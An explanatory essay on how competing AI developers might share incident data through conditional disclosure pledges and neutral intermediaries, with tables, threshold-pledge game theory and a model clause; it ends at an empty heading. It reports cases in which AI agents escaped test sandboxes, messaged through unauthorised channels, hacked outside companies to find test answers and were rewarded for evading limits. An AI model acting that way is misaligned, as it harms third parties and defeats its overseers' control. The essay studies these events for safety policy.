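# Conditional disclosure commitments and neutral intermediaries for sharing AI incident data

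## What AI incident data is and why developers keep it to themselves

Conditional disclosure commitments and neutral intermediaries are two proposed ways to get competing AI companies to share what they know about their own safety failures. In a conditional disclosure commitment, a company promises to disclose its failures if certain rivals disclose theirs or bind themselves to do so. A neutral intermediary is an outside party that receives companies' reports and holds them, pools them or releases them on agreed conditions. The companies that train frontier AI models (the most capable current general-purpose systems) test them in similar ways and run into similar problems, so each would gain from reading about the others' accidents. But if only one company reports, it alone bears the embarrassment, legal exposure and loss of customers.

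A developer here is a company that trains frontier models. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its developer or operator had authorised. A near miss is an event that could have become a harmful incident but did not. An event can be both if the system exceeded its authorisation and could have caused harm but did not. Incident data is the material that would let an outsider understand the event: logs of what the system did, the prompts it was working from, a timeline, an account of the cause and a description of the fix. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) asks developers for similar records of all safety incidents, including near misses, covering the actors involved, the causes and the responses.

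A developer may admit that an incident happened but disclose very little data about it. After the best-known incident of 2026, OpenAI published a 37-page technical post-mortem, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Meta's first statement about an incident of its own was a few sentences long, and it named the testing partner at fault and promised a full retrospective. Ball (2026), in *Meta Promised a Full Retrospective*, later complained that Meta had devoted only fifteen words to the breached website.

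It also matters whether an incident needs a victim. During a security test in May 2026, one of Google's Gemini models broke into the systems of three real companies and, by Google's account, stopped each time it identified the systems as real. Google said this did not warrant public disclosure because it had caused no harm, and likened it to a "bug bounty", in which companies pay outsiders to find their security flaws. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports both that defence and a reply from Jack Cable, who runs the security company Corridor, that models were going out of bounds and carrying out actual attacks. Under the definition above, Cable is right that these were incidents, because nobody had authorised the model to enter those systems. Whether they were also near misses depends on whether the entry itself counts as harm.

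The case for collecting near misses comes largely from aviation. Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, made this case on 28 October 2026 when he proposed an international pilot programme for AI incident reporting. He said that businesses and governments using AI models encounter serious near misses that may not trigger any existing reporting requirement but could still teach everyone something (The Straits Times, *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*).

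### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was running internal tests of how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. Its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped their isolated test environment and exchanged messages through an unauthorised channel. From 11 July, they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. They ran their own code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the post-mortem described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

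Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI had not yet connected the intrusion with its own tests. A security alert on 19 July led to an investigation that established the link the next day. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role, saying it was sharing preliminary findings to help defenders understand what had happened.

Anthropic began reviewing its own logs on 23 July and gives OpenAI's disclosure as the reason. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and within a day had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had reached the internet and broken into three organisations, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). O'Neill and Ghaffary report in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that neither Anthropic nor the organisations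 had noticed at the time. All three incidents happened in test environments built by Irregular, a Tel Aviv security company that also tested models for OpenAI, Meta and Google. Anthropic told Irregular on 27 July. Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July, and both Meta and Google learned of their own break-ins from Irregular. The order of the dates is consistent with Anthropic's call having prompted those notices, though no source states this outright. If it did, OpenAI's disclosure led, in about ten days, to the discovery of break-ins involving three other developers' models.

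The longer reports also contained lessons that other developers can use without knowing how the agents got in. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had not applied its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests, and estimated that the monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It found that 93% of the test tasks its agents discussed in their unauthorised messages came from a set of 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. The company also reported that during one training run, models had sometimes earned rewards for getting round their environment's limits, which may have strengthened the habit. In response, another developer can monitor its tests, give its models an acceptable way to give up, and check which behaviour its training rewards.

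In late May, about eight weeks before the disclosure, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message channel and reaching the internet. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. By OpenAI's account, the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know that the channel existed or what it meant. For most of those eight weeks, the finding had not reached OpenAI's own decision-makers, so the company was hardly withholding it from competitors.

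### Sharing, reporting and response

People use several words for what OpenAI did that July, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has tried to keep them apart. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief of 12 May, defines three activities:

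- Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions, needs no particular event to set it off, and serves collective learning.
- Incident reporting is a formal notice to a government body that a qualifying event has occurred. It runs one way, follows the event within a set period, and usually rests on a legal duty.
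- Incident response is the work of containing an incident and recovering from it, in real time, mostly by the affected developer's own technical, legal and security teams.

In the Hugging Face case, stopping the test runs on 19 July and reconstructing the intrusion with Hugging Face's staff counted as response. A notice to a regulator would have counted as reporting. The information that reached Anthropic was closest to sharing, but it came in a public post, was prompted by a single event and went only one way. The Forum's scheme has no separate category for public disclosure, although most of the known information about incidents spread that way in 2026. This omission matters because a public post exposes its author to customers, journalists and prosecutors at once, which a confidential note to five competitors need not do.

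The Forum's main worry is that the activities interfere with one another. If taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report to regulators, companies "will rationally limit what they share". For the same reason, the Forum would leave most near misses to voluntary channels rather than mandatory reporting. The worry is plausible, but the brief offers no data to support it, and the Forum's members are the companies that would have to do the reporting.

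A private channel existed throughout. Forum members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum says the agreement has led to concrete safety improvements but doesn't describe any. All four developers in the table below belong to the Forum, Google through Google DeepMind. Yet Anthropic says its review began with a public post. The developers may have warned each other confidentially in May or June, but nothing in their published accounts suggests that they did.

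### How long disclosure took

The table gives five cases from 2026. The sources for the Meta and Google rows are press reports in which the companies confirm the incidents: *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) and *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). The April case at OpenAI is one of six that the company released on 16 September with a new framework for disclosing such events. The Indian Express covered the release.

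| Developer and incident | Event | Developer learned of it | Developer disclosed it | Who made it public first | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: breach of Hugging Face | From 11 July | 19–20 July (early signs in late May) | 21 July | Hugging Face, 16 July | OpenAI |
| OpenAI: agents put task files on the public internet | April | No date given | 16 September | OpenAI | The Indian Express |
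| Anthropic: break-ins at three organisations | Earliest in April | 24 July | 30 July | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Meta: break-in at an outside service | No date given | From Irregular, no date given | 5 August | The Information | Griffin and Metz |
| Google: break-ins at three companies | May | End of July, from Irregular | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal | Sabin; Anews |

One of OpenAI's six cases took even longer to become public. It dated from October 2025, eleven months before the disclosure. OpenAI's agents had also broken into RubyGems, a community-run service for distributing software, in May, and the company revealed this only after the Hugging Face affair, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

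Each delay has two parts, the time a developer takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to disclose it. Anthropic took about three months to notice and six days to disclose. OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own models, and one more day to disclose that. Google learned of its incidents two months or more after they happened, then kept quiet for about seven weeks, until the newspaper asked. Only the delay after discovery is withholding, and a promise to disclose can shorten only that part. The promise might lengthen the time to notice, because a developer that must publish whatever it finds has a reason to search less hard. When a disclosure gives no date of discovery, as in OpenAI's April case, outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay was withholding.

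In two of the five cases, journalists reported the incident before the developer did. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* relied on people familiar with the matter, and Meta confirmed the story the same day. By the end of July, Irregular, a private company, knew of similar incidents at several competing developers, which is roughly what a neutral intermediary would know. But Irregular was hardly neutral, since its own test environments were part of the cause. It also notified each developer concerned but not the public.

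### Who bears the cost of a report

Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) gave the standard explanation for why developers keep incidents private in *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*. Evidence about incidents helps research, regulation and users' judgement of whom to trust. But publishing incidents damages a developer's reputation, so each developer has reason to withhold its own, especially if it cannot trust competitors to publish similar ones. They call this "a classic collective action problem", in which each party does better by holding back, but all end up worse off than if everyone had contributed.

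That argument contains two complaints. The first is that the benefit of reporting goes to others. OpenAI already had its own logs in July, and the new knowledge went to Anthropic and the other developers. The second is that a developer that reports alone looks more dangerous than rivals with the same record that said nothing. This second disadvantage shrinks as more developers report, but the first does not.

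Disclosure can harm a developer in several ways. Avin and colleagues stress damage to reputation, though delay can damage it too, and critics attacked OpenAI for disclosing too slowly. Liability is a concern when a model has broken into somebody else's computers. In the week of OpenAI's technical report, the Alabama attorney general's office subpoenaed the company, and other state attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. Disclosure can also draw regulatory attention. Within days of Meta's confirmation, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter whose signatories called for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure obligations.

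Good incident data can also expose trade secrets, because it describes how a developer trains and tests its models. OpenAI, for example, had to reveal that it had an unreleased research model comparable in scale to its flagship. Kolt and colleagues propose sending commercially sensitive details only to governments and showing rivals only the material on risks, harms and remedies. Developers may also withhold data to protect others, as when Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to avoid exposing the organisations its models had entered.

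The harm that reporting did to OpenAI is easy to overstate. The company paused some training, kept its largest planned training run on hold and spoke of "significant cost and delays to frontier research", but most of this resulted from the incident and the repairs, and partly from precautions for its next model, Astra. A developer that repaired its systems in secret would have faced the same setbacks. The subpoena is more likely to have resulted from disclosure, but Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

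The events of that summer only partly fit the collective-action account. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that the victims had missed, nine days after OpenAI had disclosed its own incidents. We would expect this if disclosure is easier once a rival has done it. Going second also let Anthropic list how its incidents were milder than OpenAI's. But seeing rivals disclose was evidently not enough to move Google, which stayed silent after three competitors had admitted to very similar events, even though, by Google's own account, its model had behaved better than theirs.

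Avin and colleagues proposed that governments could require incident sharing or, until they do, developers could disclose incidents anonymously to a trusted third party with a secure portal and transparent procedures for removing names. Their example was the AI Incident Database of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition. The database compiles public sources and developers' reports, and by 2024 it held more than 2,000 reports. Kolt and colleagues point out that it covered tangible harms from deployed systems and left out near misses, whereas the break-ins of 2026 happened in testing. Anonymity would also have helped some developers far more than others. It could not have helped OpenAI once Hugging Face had gone public and investigators were looking for the source. Google's three incidents, which were known to Irregular, Google and the companies Google contacted, are much closer to the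 case Avin and colleagues had in mind.

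## What a conditional disclosure commitment promises

In a conditional disclosure commitment, a developer promises to report its incidents if other developers do the same. AI Lab Watch, a project that scores AI companies on safety, recommended promises of this general form in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. It argued that some measures would be good if every frontier developer took them, but burdensome and ineffective if only one did. For those measures, it said, companies should commit to act "if they get assurance that all other frontier labs will too", and should explain how they could get that assurance.

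Incident reports fit that description only in part. Reporting alone puts a developer at a disadvantage, but it can be effective, since Anthropic began its own review after OpenAI's disclosure in July. A conditional disclosure commitment is therefore a second-best promise. It helps if the developer would otherwise have stayed silent, but does harm if it replaces reports the developer would have published anyway.

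For anyone to be able to tell whether a developer has kept such a promise, its wording has to settle four things:

- Whom it binds. This means both the developer making the promise and the other developers whose conduct counts towards the condition.
- What they must disclose, and to whom. A full report to the public and a summary for five competitors are very different promises.
- What triggers the duty, meaning the event after which silence breaks the promise.
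- Who decides that the trigger has occurred.

A conditional promise can be worthless if it depends on every developer joining. AI Lab Watch's wording requires all other frontier developers to join, and at least one seems unlikely to. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has rejected calls for industry-wide coordination on safety standards and thinks each company should answer for its own products, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). Meta could block a disclosure promise with this condition by not joining. A threshold pledge avoids this problem because it takes effect once a stated number of other developers join, whichever they are.

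The definition of an incident matters just as much. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents hijacked a dormant German wiki. Company officials knew and chose not to disclose it, according to Reuters reporting in The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI later said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. OpenAI could therefore have promised to disclose "security incidents" and still not reported the hijacking. A promise to disclose every event in which a system acted outside its authorisation would have required a report, assuming nobody had authorised the agents to take over the site.

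An outsider is best placed to decide whether the condition has been met. A developer that judges for itself can keep finding its rivals' reports incomplete, while its rivals have the opposite bias because they want its reports. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan a joint body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, whose main task would be to set benchmarks for the three companies' public safety commitments. Ruling on whether a disclosure condition has been met would be a natural extension of that work, though ETV Bharat does not mention incident disclosure among the body's planned tasks.

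### Signatures, audits and reports as triggers

A developer can make its duty to disclose depend on whether rivals sign the same pledge, follow a reporting process that an outsider has audited, or actually report an incident. The table shows the simplest case, in which developer A's promise depends on one rival, B. In the top two rows, B has already signed the pledge or passed the audit.

| Trigger for A's duty | B has an incident and reports it | B has no incident | B hides an incident |
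|---|---|---|---|
| B signs the same pledge | A must report | A must report | A must report |
| B follows an audited reporting process | A must report | A must report | A must report until the auditor catches B |
| B reports an incident | A must report | A may stay silent | A may stay silent |

If A's duty depends on an actual report from B, B can't honestly trigger it without having had an incident, as the middle column shows. A also can't tell whether B has a clean record or is concealing an incident, because the entries in the two right-hand columns of that row are the same.

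The problem gets worse with more rivals. Suppose that A requires a report from each of five rivals, and that each has a 60% chance of having an incident in a given year, independently of the others. Even if all five are perfectly honest, the chance that they all have something to report is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If one of the five is much safer than the rest, with a 10% chance of an incident, the figure drops to 0.6⁴ × 0.1, or about 1.3%. The safest company in the industry would be keeping all the others quiet. (These numbers are invented, and real incidents are not independent. Several of the break-ins in 2026 happened in test environments from the same supplier, which makes it likelier that many developers have something to report at once.)

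A could ask for a report from just one of the five. On the same numbers, the chance of at least one incident among them is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. But then a trivial report is enough to trigger the duty. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* describes one of OpenAI's six cases of 16 September, in which a user asked a model for the source of an answer about lake sizes. The model uploaded a file of its own to cite and did not tell the user. It would be odd if a report like that obliged a competitor to publish the details of a break-in at another company. A could demand reports of similar seriousness, but somebody would have to compare them, and A would still not have to publish until a rival reported a similarly serious incident.

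Signatures avoid all these problems, because any developer can sign on any day, whatever its safety record, and everyone can see whether it has. But B can sign, report nothing and still hold A to its commitment, as the top row of the table shows. An audited process is better evidence of what B does, provided the auditor can look for incidents that B has not reported, and a rival with nothing to report can still qualify. It is more intrusive, because B has to let someone inspect its logs. It also takes time to set up, and no developer will start if each waits for the others.

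### Unilateral, matching and if-then promises

Unilateral disclosure is one of several promises that resemble a conditional commitment. The developer reports its own incidents whatever its rivals do, so there is no condition that requires anyone to monitor them. Rivals might follow, but the developer takes the risk that they won't.

A matching promise is made after a rival has already committed. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to give outside evaluators permanent access of the kind its employees have. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called this a great idea and wrote "we will do the same". Because Anthropic had already committed, the condition was met and OpenAI's promise was in practice unconditional. Altman did not say what OpenAI would do if Anthropic later withdrew.

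The difference is what the first mover knows. Anthropic could not have relied on a promise that OpenAI had yet to make. If OpenAI had announced in August that it would admit evaluators as soon as one competitor did, Amodei could have counted on OpenAI to follow when he was deciding whether to commit. A conditional disclosure commitment is supposed to give a developer that kind of assurance before it reports, while it can still affect the decision. The assurance isn't always necessary, since the two companies agreed within a day on an intrusive measure without any prior conditional promise. But they could expect good publicity from admitting evaluators, which a developer can't expect from publishing a break-in.

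An if-then commitment is also conditional, but its condition concerns the developer's own model. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, explained in a 2024 introduction to these commitments that if a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and must delay development or release if they are missing. The main example is a model that can guide a malicious person through making a chemical or biological weapon. Its developer could release it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and would have to store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

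A conditional disclosure commitment depends much more on outside verification than a commitment triggered by a model's capabilities. A developer can test its own model for a capability, although the tests are imperfect, but it cannot test whether a rival is hiding incidents. Both kinds of commitment still rely on indirect evidence. In the weapons example, the ideal test would be to give novices the model and see whether they could build a weapon. Since nobody can run that experiment, developers use easier tasks and can leave a margin by acting once the results suggest that the capability is close. Similarly, an audited reporting process provides indirect evidence of whether a rival reports everything it should, which nobody can observe directly.

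An if-then commitment can also win support from people who disagree about the danger, because those who think the capability is decades away expect the commitment to require little of them. The same feature makes a conditional disclosure commitment easy to abuse, since a developer that is sure Meta will never sign can promise to publish everything once Meta does.

Some if-then policies contain clauses that let a developer loosen its commitments depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* commits the company not to release a model that reaches its "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. For a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if it can confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system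 without similar protection. OpenAI must then acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than that developer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not ready. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that version 3 had dropped this pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

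These clauses let a developer relax an existing duty when rivals are careless, whereas a conditional disclosure commitment creates a duty to report when rivals are open. The difference matters most when nobody is sure what the rivals are doing. OpenAI has to confirm a competitor's conduct before it may weaken its safeguards, so they stay in place until it does, but a developer with a conditional disclosure commitment may stay silent while it is unsure.

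### OpenAI's disclosure framework

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, released on 16 September 2026, is the most detailed text for testing the four-part definition. It binds only OpenAI, and the reports go to the public. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI defines misalignment as behaviour that does not fit a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints. This includes unauthorised actions, escapes from oversight and spontaneous coordination between AI systems, at any stage from development to public use. According to a separate Gulf News article, an event need not have harmed anyone or be part of a pattern.

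That scope appears wide enough to cover the German wiki, and OpenAI could no longer argue that an episode had to be a security incident to deserve a report. It might still use its other excuse, that the behaviour resembled something it had already reported, because it does not promise to publish every unusual output. The scope also leaves out harm from a model that works as intended, which would still be an incident under the definition used here.

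*OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes a process in which OpenAI itself makes the final decision on whether to disclose an incident. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, which generally involve third parties, take longer and have no fixed timetable. The company may publish an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but legal and security obligations can delay the details. Employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

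The deadlines are therefore firmest for the mildest cases. According to Varghese in *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, OpenAI said that the Hugging Face breach would have gone on the slow track. Delay is reasonable when a hasty report can expose a victim whose systems are still open to attack. But a rival whose own duty to disclose depended on OpenAI's reports would have no date by which to expect the important ones.

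Each published report is meant to cover what happened, any harm, how OpenAI discovered the behaviour and what it will do next. OpenAI warned that its first six reports described individual instances and did not indicate how often such behaviour occurs. A rival could not use the number of reports to judge whether OpenAI was reporting everything.

Nothing in the process depends on other developers. Kai Chen, who leads alignment research at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the company was acting voluntarily because the industry had no explicit disclosure standards, and that he hoped the framework would inform shared standards and regulation. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* quotes OpenAI calling it a first step towards rules on which instances developers should disclose and what their reports should contain. Those rules would specify what developers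 must disclose under a conditional commitment. The company also plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express. Objective criteria would be even more useful in a conditional promise than in a unilateral one, because two developers using their own judgement can claim to follow the same rules while one publishes ten times as much as the other.

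Altman has argued against making safety conditional at all. He criticized companies that say they will "only be responsible if other companies are responsible", and said "There should be no qualifier on that". He was talking about slowing down and behaving responsibly in general, but the complaint applies to disclosure too. A developer that promises to report once its rivals do has told the public that, until then, it may know about incidents and keep them to itself. This drawback is a good reason to report unilaterally if the developer is willing to, but a weaker reason to oppose a conditional promise from a developer that would otherwise say nothing. The developer can also reduce the drawback by promising to report if rivals do, without saying that it will report only if they do.

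In its later proposals, OpenAI asks for common rules without making its own conduct depend on them. On 21 September it published *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which calls for common incident reporting protocols. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026) explains that the protocols would cover how to classify, track and report incidents, and that each national government would decide whether and how to write the standards into its law. A developer's duty would then begin when its government acted, regardless of what its competitors had done.

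The reasoning in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is closer to that behind a conditional promise. The post proposes limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities and would require developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. Developers would set common benchmarks using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and other tests. OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. It cited the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards, which would let developers be cautious without losing ground to rivals, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence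 to preserve human control* (2026).

A developer that reports incidents when others do not faces a similar disadvantage. But the proposal is not a conditional disclosure commitment. It calls on other leading developers to make the same commitment without specifying how many must agree before OpenAI is bound. Its limits also depend on capabilities and safeguards, as in an if-then commitment, and they restrict what developers may build rather than requiring disclosure.

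No developer appears to have published a promise to disclose its incidents only if rivals do the same. A private agreement could contain one. The members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to share information, but no public account of their agreement describes such a condition. Developers' promises on incidents and evaluators have been unilateral or have matched a rival's earlier move.

### A model clause

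The clause below is invented, because there is no real example to examine. Its trigger combines signatures with an audit, so developers with clean records count and those that merely sign do not. It requires only two other developers, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could begin without Meta. As soon as a developer signs, it must keep a record, warn anyone affected and admit the auditor. The duty to warn partly answers Altman's objection, because victims would not have to wait for the developer's competitors. The auditor can also check every signatory before any of them sends a report to the others.

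The reports go only to the other signatories, not to the public, which limits embarrassment but also means fewer people learn from them. The 30-day limit is much longer than OpenAI's targets for simple cases, but it also covers complex ones. Developers don't have to share incidents they discovered before the trigger, which would probably make it easier for them to sign but leaves those incidents unreported. An annex would name the auditor, list the developers that count, and define an incident and a near miss.

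> From the day it signs, the developer will record every incident and near miss involving its models, notify any outside party affected, and let the auditor named in the annex inspect the record. Once the auditor certifies that at least two other developers listed in the annex have signed this clause and are keeping such a record, the developer will report each incident and near miss it discovers after that to every signatory within 30 days of discovery. A signatory counts towards the two even if it has nothing to report. The developer may always disclose sooner or more widely. If the auditor withdraws the certificate, the developer no longer has to report new discoveries to the other signatories.

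## When mutual pledges leave everyone silent

Several developers can sign conditional disclosure commitments, follow them exactly and still never publish a report. This is easier to see if each pledge is treated as a logical statement about who discloses. In the earlier example, developers A and B both have incidents to report, and each either discloses or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. The table shows which of these would break A's pledge under three wordings.

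| Outcome | "A discloses only if B does" | "A discloses if B does" | "A discloses exactly if B does" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both disclose | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Only A discloses | Broken | Kept | Broken |
| Only B discloses | Kept | Broken | Broken |
| Neither discloses | Kept | Kept | Kept |

If A pledges to disclose "only if" B does, A can keep the pledge by staying silent forever, even after B has published everything, because the pledge only forbids A to disclose alone. A pledge to disclose "if" B does creates an obligation only when B discloses. "Exactly if" combines the two, so A must disclose if B does and stay silent otherwise.

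An outcome, in which each developer either discloses or stays silent, is consistent if it breaks no developer's pledge. Suppose that A and B each promise to disclose if the other does. Joint disclosure and joint silence are then both consistent, so both developers can say nothing for years and truthfully claim to be keeping their word. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) warn about conditional promises with a similar case, in which two players who each commit to match the other may both cooperate or both refuse.

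Other pairs of pledges have no consistent outcome. Suppose A promises to disclose exactly if B does, and B promises to disclose exactly if A does not. If A discloses, B must stay silent, so A must stay silent too. But then B must disclose, and so must A. B's promise is perverse, but more natural promises can conflict in the same way. Kalai and colleagues imagine two retailers that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both advertisements. Two developers that each promised to publish more incident reports than any competitor would have the same problem.

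### Five developers with different thresholds

Suppose five developers, A to E, make threshold pledges. A and B will each disclose once one other developer does, C needs two others, D needs three and E needs all four. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines an actor's threshold as the point where the net benefits of joining in begin to exceed the net costs, so A and B are the most willing to disclose and E is the least.

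To determine what each developer must do, we can read the pledges as "exactly if", meaning that a developer discloses when its threshold is met and not otherwise. With a plain "if", a developer could always disclose early, so all five could disclose without breaking a pledge, however high the thresholds were. That freedom is worth keeping in a real pledge, but it doesn't help determine what anyone has to do.

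Five developers can disclose or stay silent in 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but only two of these keep every pledge. If all five stay silent, nobody has to disclose, because nobody sees another developer disclosing. If all five disclose, each sees four others disclosing, which is enough even for E. Any other combination breaks at least one pledge. For example, if only A and B disclose, C sees two others disclosing and has to join them.

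If E refuses outright, the other four can still disclose, because each of them sees three others and D, the most demanding of the four, needs exactly three. If instead A drops its condition and discloses whatever happens, the pledges are no longer consistent with everyone staying silent. B sees one discloser and follows, C sees two, D sees three and E sees four, so all five disclose.

Things go very differently if each developer requires all four others. The table lists every consistent outcome under both sets of pledges.

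| Change | Thresholds of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 4 | All thresholds 4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody, or all five | Nobody, or all five |
| A discloses unconditionally | All five | A alone, or all five |
| E refuses outright | Nobody, or A, B, C and D | Nobody |
| B refuses outright | Nobody | Nobody |

When every threshold is four, a refusal by any developer defeats the whole arrangement. One developer disclosing unconditionally doesn't help much either, because four must do so before the fifth is obliged to. With the mixed thresholds, the result depends heavily on who refuses. If E refuses, only E's reports are lost, but if B refuses, all the reports are lost. E can no longer find four others, and without E and B, D can find only two. That leaves C with only A, and then A with nobody. All the others depend on B in this example, although a developer that needs only one other to disclose may look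 like an unimportant signatory.

One merit of the demanding pledges is that E gets nothing by refusing when every threshold is four. With mixed thresholds, the other four publish even if E refuses. If E is allowed to read their reports, it gets the lessons without the embarrassment of publishing its own.

*The Conditional Contribution Mechanism for the Provision of Public Goods* (Reischmann, 2015) examines this temptation. Each participant names the total number of contributors, itself included, at which it is willing to contribute. In one example, five identical people each gain from joint contributions as long as at least three of them contribute. Two name 4, two name 3 and one refuses, so four people contribute. If one of those who named 4 lowers the number to 3, the other person who named 4 can withdraw, and the remaining three must keep contributing and are worse off than before. Reischmann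 calls the lower number "exploitable". A developer therefore shouldn't necessarily name the smallest group it could tolerate, particularly once a larger group has formed.

*The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings* (Reischmann and Oechssler, 2018) proves that if participants avoid exploitable numbers as they adjust to one another, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. The proof relies on participants revising their numbers over many rounds, but developers probably would not revise a published pledge that often.

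### Why somebody has to choose the outcome

Threshold pledges can never contradict each other in the way that A's and B's "exactly if" pledges did above. One more developer disclosing can bring another's threshold closer, but cannot move it further away. This is enough to guarantee a largest consistent outcome, which a simple procedure will find:

1. List every developer that has signed a threshold pledge.
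2. Strike off each developer that has too few others on the list.
3. Repeat until there is nobody left to strike off.

Everyone still on the list has enough others on it to meet their condition, while those removed had too few and still do, because the list has only become shorter. The final list is therefore consistent. It also includes every other consistent group, because the members of such a group always have enough of one another on the list, so the procedure never removes them. Sometimes the list ends up empty, and then silence is the only consistent outcome.

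Tarski (1955) proved the general result behind this in *A Lattice-Theoretical Fixpoint Theorem and Its Applications*. The version in Cousot and Cousot (1979), *Constructive Versions of Tarski's Fixed Point Theorems*, guarantees both a largest and a smallest "fixed point", which here means an outcome that stays the same when everyone applies their pledge to it. The smallest can be found by starting with nobody disclosing and adding each developer whose threshold has been reached. In the original example, this procedure adds nobody, so the smallest consistent outcome is silence, while the largest is disclosure by all five. When A discloses unconditionally, the smallest outcome also becomes disclosure by all five.

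Reischmann's mechanism picks the largest K such that at least K participants named a number no higher than K. If the five developers include themselves in the total, their numbers are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 5. All five named 5 or less, so K is 5. If E refuses, four developers still named 4 or less, and K is 4. But if all five would have named 5 and one refuses, only four named 5, so K drops to 0.

The pledges don't determine whether the developers end up at the largest consistent outcome or the smallest. All five might prefer full disclosure and still stay silent while waiting for each other. Bastianello and Ismail (2021), in *Conditional strategy equilibrium*, count a set of pledges as an agreement only if one consistent outcome is at least as good for everyone as any other. That condition may not hold for long, because a developer that was happy to sign could later have a humiliating incident and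 come to prefer silence.

Bastianello and Ismail assume that if the pledges produce no agreement, every player gets a payoff of zero, the worst available. With four or more players, this assumption allows any outcome to be sustained, however bad, because the other players' pledges can be written so that no player can reach a different agreement by changing its own. Developers that want their pledges to lead to disclosure therefore need a default rule for when the pledges produce no agreement, such as one that the largest consistent outcome binds everyone in it.

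Somebody has to apply that rule. Peters and Szentes (2009), in *Definable and Contractible Contracts*, object that contracts which react to other parties' actions can be ambiguous or contradictory, so an outside mediator has to choose the outcome. In their view, this defeats the purpose of letting the parties contract among themselves. The objection is weaker for threshold pledges because the mediator has no discretion, and anyone can check the answer once the thresholds are public. But somebody still has to collect the thresholds, do the count and announce when the duties begin, and the developers have to agree beforehand to be bound by the announcement. The auditor's certificate serves this purpose in the model clause above.

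### First movers and entry-into-force clauses

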